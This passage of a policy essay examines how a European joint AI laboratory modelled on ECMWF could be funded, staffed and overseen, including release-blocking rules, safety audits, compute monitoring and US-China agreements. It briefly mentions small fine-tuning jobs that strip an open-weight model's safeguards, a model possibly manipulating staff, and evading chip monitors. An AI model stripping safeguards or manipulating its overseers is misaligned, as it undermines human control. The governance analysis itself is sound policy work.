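But the growth is unlikely to continue for that long, because companies would run out of money too. A laboratory that accepted being a year behind could also spend much less than the leaders, since better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given result. Its models would be good enough for translating laws or helping doctors with paperwork, but they would leave a government poorly placed to defend its networks against the newest models.

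Europe already has a cheaper project for everyday uses. In June 2026 the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model for all 24 official EU languages (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*). The model will have more than 400 billion parameters. If it used all of them for every token and learned from 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 25 million GPU-hours by the rule of thumb used earlier. EFAI's planned computing would be enough for four such runs a year. But a model this large may still not be among the world's best, and the estimate excludes the failed experiments that come before a successful run.

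### Staff, speed and rivalry

Money alone would not make a joint laboratory competitive, because experienced AI researchers are scarce. In September 2026 AMD, one of EFAI's funders, agreed to pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, the company of the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who was to become AMD's chief scientist (Downing (2026), in *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). That is several times EFAI's whole starting budget. The price shows what companies will pay to get a good team, although it also covered technology and expected profits and so does not measure what researchers earn.

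If EFAI spent half its private money on salaries, it could pay 200 people an average of €400,000 a year, including the employer's costs. That would attract many good researchers, especially those who want to publish, but it would not keep someone whom a company offered several million. ECMWF staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, an advantage that an EDIC cannot offer.

The objection that treaties are slow is weaker now than when CFG and others first made their proposals, because EFAI's founders and CFG have both chosen legal forms that need no new treaty. These forms work best for EU countries, however, and a group that wanted Britain, Canada and Japan as full and equal members might still need a treaty. The annual decisions can be slow under any legal form. ECMWF's next supercomputer has taken almost three years from the first work on a replacement to the planned contract date,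 although its members agree on what it is for.

Rivalry between the members is harder to prevent by design. SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, describes the stakes in *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*: "Frontier AI encodes values and power." France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, and would not want a joint laboratory to take Mistral's staff or customers. EFAI's founders try to avoid this conflict by choosing research that companies are not doing yet and handing the results to start-ups. The conflict may return when a project succeeds and each government wants the new company in its own country.

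Military use could also divide the members. France, Germany, Italy and Poland belong to EFAI and are also involved in the planned AI defence centre in Rennes. If EFAI's researchers developed a much better way to control drones, those four governments might want to keep it secret, while Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands could insist on the promise of open science. Under ECMWF's rules, three states in a group of seven could block a change of policy.

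Some researchers think Europe should pursue less ambitious goals. Before Germany announced a cooperation with Nvidia on AI chips in October 2026, experts assessed the plan in a collection of statements, *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026). They considered it sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software, and thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications. ECMWF's experience with AIFS, its AI weather forecasting system, supports this view.

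SPRIND has organised a competition and rejects the idea of one shared laboratory. Up to ten teams receive up to €25 million each in stages, and after two years at most three remain. SPRIND then helps each remaining team raise up to €1 billion. The winners would be companies, so governments would have less control over who used the models than in a consortium. But SPRIND can drop a weak team after a few months. Seven governments would find it much harder to close a failing laboratory in which each had invested computers, staff and reputation.

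## What safety oversight a consortium could provide

Governments that own an AI laboratory together can stop it from releasing a dangerous model, if enough of them agree in time. They have far less control over each other's national laboratories, and even less over a company in California. Similarly, each weather treaty gives its Council extensive powers over the organisation and some over users of its equipment or data, but does not let the organisation regulate anyone else.

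### How far the existing powers reach

| Whose AI | Powers in the weather treaties | What an AI treaty would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The consortium's own models | Approval of the programme, budget and large purchases; distribution policy; dismissal of the Director-General | Compulsory tests, and a right to stop a single training run or release |
| Outside users of its computers | Control of computing time and conditions on access | A right to know what users are running and to stop it |
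| Members' national laboratories | None, apart from expelling a member that breaks the treaty | Promises to report large training runs, admit inspectors and respect limits |
| Private companies | None, apart from contracts with suppliers and customers | Laws in each member country that oblige companies to admit the consortium's testers |

A Council with ECMWF's powers could keep a risky project out of the four-year programme or refuse to buy the computer for it. But governments would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. If they approved a programme to build a better general-purpose model every year, the laboratory could train dozens of models without another vote. ECMWF's Convention also lets the Council suspend or dismiss the Director-General. A similar power would give the laboratory's head a reason to be careful, but using it after a model was released would not undo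 the release.

The laboratory would control outside users through its computer, where it could see how many chips each job used and end any job. ECMWF's Convention also allows the Centre to offer computing under co-operation agreements only to Member States' public agencies. But if the laboratory adopted ECMWF's allocation rules, it could not ask members what most of their jobs were for.

Measuring computing use would catch a large training run but miss many small, harmful jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². In the 10,000-GPU cluster imagined earlier, the smallest payer's 36 GPUs would take about eight days to reach the monitoring threshold and more than two years to reach the ban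 threshold. The eight-hour job that adapted a model to Estonian legal texts needed only about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, and a job of that size could also strip an open-weight model's safeguards so that it answers dangerous questions. The laboratory would therefore need a right to inspect what its users ran, and some of them would respond by renting chips elsewhere.

A consortium would find it harder to oversee its members' own laboratories. Météo-France and the Met Office run their own weather models, and ECMWF's Convention does not require them to get the Centre's permission to do so. If a member of an AI consortium with the same rules trained a dangerous model at its defence ministry, the other members could do very little. They could expel a state for breaking its obligations, but training the model would not break any.

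A new treaty could add such obligations. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) suggests that members agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside a joint project. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.) The promise would achieve little unless members could check that the others were keeping it.

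The consortium could bind companies only by contract. It could deny its model to a company that ignored its safety rules, much as EUMETSAT suspended the licences of Russian users, but a company with a better model of its own would lose nothing. EU members already have the AI Act, under which a joint evaluation body could work for the European Commission. Developers elsewhere would have to co-operate only if they wanted to sell in the members' countries.

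### A model fails its test two weeks before release

Suppose a joint laboratory with 23 members and ECMWF's rules plans to publish a model's parameters on 15 March. On 1 March its testers find that the model can probably guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such tests are not fully reliable, but this result is alarming enough to need a decision, and the Council does not meet again until early July.

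In an AI consortium modelled on ECMWF, the staff who test a model couldn't stop its release. Everyone who works at ECMWF is under the Director-General's authority, and the Convention gives employees no way to take a safety concern to the Council. A worried government also can't order its nationals on the staff to stop work, because the rule that protects staff from political pressure forbids it.

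The Director-General can stop the release in minutes, because the Convention allows the chief executive to take all measures necessary for the Centre to function properly. In practice, most dangerous releases would end this way. But the Director-General also proposed the project, and may have promised ministers a model by the spring. A Director-General who thought the safeguards were good enough could go ahead, and the Convention doesn't require them to tell the Council about the failed test first. The twelve scientists on the advisory committee might hear about the test, since the Director-General must keep them informed about the programme, but any objection they made would not be binding.

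If the news reaches governments, the Council's President or any eight of the 23 members can call a special meeting. The Convention sets no notice period, so the Council could in principle meet within days. At least 12 states would have to attend, and their delegates would need instructions from ministries that may not have heard of the model.

The Council can also vote by post on urgent matters, but its rules give members up to 30 days. A ballot that opened on 1 March could close on 31 March, 16 days after the release. If 12 governments voted to stop the release before it happened, they would already have decided a simple-majority vote, and the Director-General would presumably obey. Otherwise, the Director-General could publish the model while governments were still voting. The Convention does not specify who may start a postal vote or whether the disputed action must wait for the result.

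It is also unclear which majority they would need. An order to delay one model looks like an ordinary decision, which needs only a simple majority. But if the Council had already adopted a policy of publishing its models, supporters of the release could argue that the order changed that policy and needed a double two-thirds majority. If ten states voted for the order, six voted against it and seven did not reply, it would pass by a simple majority but fail under the double two-thirds rule, however much the ten states pay. The states would be arguing about which rule applied with a few days left before the release.

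Suspending the Director-General would take two-thirds of the votes and be just as slow. The Council would then have to appoint an acting head, who would still have to cancel the release. The laboratory's immunity would bar the host country from sending in the police unless it treated the release as a threat to its own security.

Even stopping publication would not keep the model contained if members had a free licence like ECMWF's.

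Without a special meeting or a quick vote, the parameters would have been public for more than three months by July. An AI treaty should therefore provide that a failed test automatically suspends the release until members vote to lift the suspension. Inaction by slow or indifferent governments would then delay the release rather than allow it.

### Approval before a large training run

Waiting until release also leaves some dangers untouched, because thieves can steal a model that the laboratory has not yet released and staff can misuse it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes earlier checks for a project run by the United States government. A board of technical experts would have to approve the work at four stages:

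1. before the main training run
2. after that run, before further training refines the model
3. before staff use the model in their own work
4. whenever the model gets access to more data, computers or other systems

At each stage, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step was safe enough. The board could approve that step only by a supermajority.

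The main drawback for a joint laboratory would be delay. At €2 per GPU-hour, leaving a 10,000-GPU cluster idle for two weeks would waste about €6.7 million. The laboratory could avoid most of that loss by preparing the safety case during the previous run or lending the chips to other users.

The larger difficulty is scientific, because developers can't yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A strict board might have to stop the laboratory's main project for years. Governments that had just paid for a cluster would then press the board to accept a weaker case.

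Governments would probably agree to such checks on their own laboratory, since they would approve its programme anyway. But they should not require ECMWF's double two-thirds majority for every training run, because eight states could then hold up training for reasons unrelated to safety, such as where to build the next data centre. An expert board that considered only safety would be harder to misuse.

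### Safety experts who can go past the Director-General

ECMWF has advisory committees for science, finance, technical matters, policy and data policy, but lists none for safety. It could create one without amending its treaty, because a simple majority of the Council can set up an advisory committee and decide who sits on it. The members, unlike those of the scientific committee, would not have to come from a list drawn up by the Director-General. But the treaty would have to be amended to let the committee stop a release against the Director-General's wishes.

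CFG's plan for a "CERN for AI" includes two independent expert boards that would report to the member states' representatives. The Mission Alignment Board would carry out internal audits, protected from interference by management, and publish parts of them. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on whether to train larger models and who should get them. It would also help write the laboratory's safety rules, share responsibility for applying them and audit the results, so it would partly be checking its own work. CFG could fix this by having the Mission Alignment Board do those audits instead.

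Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line when they see a fault. Staff would take their concerns to a duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. More senior staff would have to approve any pause longer than an hour, and a serious dispute would go to the board. A saboteur could raise false alarms, but pausing 10,000 GPUs for an hour would cost only about €20,000, and a missed warning could cost far more.

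Emergency messages can also reach governments quickly if somebody sets up the channel beforehand. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a 1959 American system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint laboratory with 23 members would need something similar, with a named person on call in each capital.

Ten full-time safety experts at €400,000 each would cost €4 million a year, or about 1% of the resources estimated earlier for EFAI. Governments would readily accept an advisory committee at that price, but they would be more reluctant to give experts a veto, especially over a model their ministers wanted. ECMWF's rule for disputed payments suggests a compromise. The head of testing could refuse to approve a model, and the Director-General could overrule this only after sending written reasons to every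 government and waiting 60 days.

### A safety audit modelled on the financial one

ECMWF's financial auditors are more independent of its management than its scientific advisers are. According to ECMWF's financial regulations, the Finance Committee, made up of state representatives, proposes the arrangements for appointing the auditors and drafts the letter that sets out their task.

An AI treaty could give a team from a national AI institute the same access as the financial auditors have. Once a year the team would check that staff had run the required tests, reported failures and protected the parameters. It would also repeat some of the tests. Ten specialists working for three months would cost about €1 million at the salaries assumed above.

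Finding auditors would be harder than paying them. Few countries have a suitable institute, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that people who understand both AI and auditing are rare. If the consortium changed its auditors as regularly as ECMWF does, it would soon have to look outside its membership, with the advantage that the new auditors' governments would have no money in the laboratory.

Governments would be more likely to accept an audit than any of the other additions, because they are used to audits and would still make every decision themselves. The weakness of an audit is its timing, since one held each autumn would have found the failed test of 1 March half a year too late.

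Hastings-Woodhouse therefore adds a separate team to estimate the chance of a catastrophe before each new stage of development. The team would not help manage the risk, so it would have less reason to understate it. Its estimates would be rough, because there is no well-established method for making them, but a sudden rise would still be a useful warning.

### Limits on who holds the model

A joint laboratory could also make it difficult for one government to take the model. MacAskill proposes encrypting the parameters, if that proves feasible, and giving each founding country a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. If there were nine founders, six would have to take part, so neither the host nor the largest funder could decrypt it alone.

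This would protect a stored model better than one in use. Chips normally have to decrypt the parameters to run the model, and whoever controls the machines then may be able to copy the parameters. MacAskill also wants every founding country to have access to switches that can shut down the data centres. Half the computing would be in the United States, and MacAskill concedes that the US government might not accept the switches.

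CFG would share models more widely. Qualified companies could license the parameters in return for funding. The laboratory would run the most dangerous models itself and offer only hosted access to them. However, each company's copy would give thieves another target, and if the laboratory discovered a new danger a year later, it would have to get all the copies back.

Strict limits would cost little compared with training, though they would slow the staff. The political obstacle is that many governments would join so that nobody could cut them off from a strong model. They might give up their right to a copy in return for the guaranteed share of use and the backup site suggested earlier. Negotiators should settle this before the model exists, because a government is unlikely to hand back a copy that its army already uses.

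### A right to inspect

A single clause lifting the joint laboratory's own immunity would be enough to give safety inspectors a right to inspect it. The clause would be easy to add, and members could hardly object to inspections of something they own.

Inspecting members' national laboratories and companies would be much more ambitious. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a gradual approach modelled on nuclear inspections. Companies would first report large training runs and data centres, then give auditors records of how much they used their chips. One technique is to send coded questions to chips at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Auditors could check for this without seeing anyone's data. Physical inspections would come later.

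Scher and colleagues would go further and allow large groups of AI chips only in monitored facilities. Their limit is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would therefore cover many universities and medium-sized companies, and a consortium would need a large inspectorate to enforce it. France and Germany would be very unlikely to let another member's inspectors into a military data centre. A duty to report the largest training runs, with visits by agreement, is a more realistic start.

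Belfield's proposal gives countries a reason to accept inspections, because only countries with approved safety rules could import advanced chips. Many steps in making these chips each depend on only one to three companies, so exporters could enforce the restriction. A European consortium could not enforce it alone, since the main chip designers are American. The Netherlands, a member of EFAI, would have some influence as the home of ASML, which makes machines that the leading chip factories need.

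When Belfield wrote, an order President Biden had issued in 2023 required American developers to notify their government of the largest training runs. That order ended in January 2025, after a change of president. A treaty takes longer to agree, but it is harder to undo after a single election.

### Would a joint laboratory make AI safer?

Even a well-supervised laboratory could increase the overall danger by adding another competitor. Companies that feared being overtaken by it might test their own models less. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues model technology races and suggest that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. They also suggest that safety research can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

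How serious this is depends on what the laboratory tries to build. EFAI's budget is too small to frighten the leading companies, but a laboratory on the scale of CFG's "CERN for AI" might well frighten them, since its purpose is to build some of the most advanced systems.

Supporters can reply that a public laboratory would share its safety research with everyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that this kind of co-operation could succeed even if other agreements fail, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a study by Ding, discussed in Hatz's review, found that complex safety technology is harder to share, because helping a rival use it can reveal secrets.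 A method for testing models would therefore be easier to share than a method for training them safely.

This reply is a better argument for a safety laboratory than for one that builds frontier models. Researchers can do much of the work on open-weight models, or on a company's model if they have access. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems, but before spending €30 billion to build its own, the laboratory would have to show that it could not study them any other way.

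A joint laboratory could also spread dangerous knowledge. If each member independently had a 2% chance of leaking the parameters each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 13% with seven members and about 37% with 23. Ord, another author in Hatz's review, found that Soviet spies got key ideas even from the closely guarded American atomic bomb project.

A reply in the discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests limiting membership, imposing strict security on contractors and giving founders only encrypted pieces of the model. Members would also have less reason to build or publish frontier models of their own. These measures would help if members gave up their own projects, but otherwise the joint laboratory would end up training engineers for 23 national programmes.

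A third complaint is that governments would be approving their own project, and a council that had spent billions of euros on a model would not be a neutral judge of its safety. But companies today also make most of these decisions about their own models, and governments with different interests are more likely to disagree than a chief executive's own team. The treaty could require the consent of experts who gain nothing from the release, as well as letting outsiders repeat the tests. CFG's board of state representatives would have no formal outside supervisor, so its critics would have to rely on published audits and national parliaments.

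*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that companies continue to develop AI within a framework set by government, which it presents as more practical than a project like CERN, especially if AGI arrives soon. Governments would avoid creating another competitor and could judge the models without having built them. But the companies would still be racing, which a single shared project is supposed to stop.

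### What one shared project would require of the United States and China

In a race, a developer that finds a fault has a reason to keep going, because a six-month pause might let a rival take the lead. If all frontier development took place in one project, its managers could pause without being overtaken. MacAskill considers this one of the main attractions of an international project, along with making it harder for any one country to use AI to establish a dictatorship. But this freedom to pause depends on the project having a monopoly, which a European laboratory would not have.

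In MacAskill's own design, the United States would lead a project with a small group of allies. The design draws on Intelsat, which several countries founded to run the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that accepted the project's rules. The remaining 23% would be for sale, and companies could buy shares but not vote.

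The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought all the shares on sale and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining points, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so the allies could block a major decision only through the rule about founders, which MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out.

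The United States would still have to bring its leading companies' frontier work into the project and let allies delay a release that an American president wanted. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes MacAskill's proposal, tries to make these concessions easier to accept by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions. It also suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. MacAskill is unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. He has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve more of the safety problem than expected.

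China would have to give up more and would get less in return. It would not be a founder, though it could join later. If it stayed outside and agreed to stop training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a small shareholding and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also have to trust a project in which its main rival made most of the decisions. If China refused, the United States and its allies would still be racing against it, with more money.

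The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, is a discouraging precedent. It would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China would probably need a similar shared fear about AI before either accepted a monopoly that it did not control.

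Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give the two countries equal positions from the start. Their proposed agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, possibly for decades. A jointly monitored project might follow once researchers knew how to control such a system. Both governments would have to reveal where their AI chips were, admit inspectors and restrict some research. The research limits matter because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² to give the same protection.

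The agreement would have to cover Europe too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused as well, developers elsewhere would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. EFAI's planned computers could perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the proposed ban, in about two and a half days, so its members would have to give up any large training run.

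Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. Rendall and colleagues are a little more hopeful about China, which they think is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They also note that the US government has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. But President Trump still describes AI as a contest the United States must win, and China may start racing if it believes the Americans already are.

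A smaller first step would be a short pause in development when AI reaches an agreed danger point. Another paper in Forethought's series proposes that the United States stop frontier development for one month when AI passes set thresholds, and use the time to negotiate treaties with other countries. Under ECMWF's rules, a single postal vote can take a month, so negotiators would need draft treaties ready before the pause began.

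They would also need ways to check that everyone had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing these outside the secret part of an AI project, because engineers can build chip-monitoring tools without seeing a frontier model, and foreign partners can help. A European evaluation body could do this work at modest cost and let American and Chinese engineers try to defeat the tools before either government had to rely on them.
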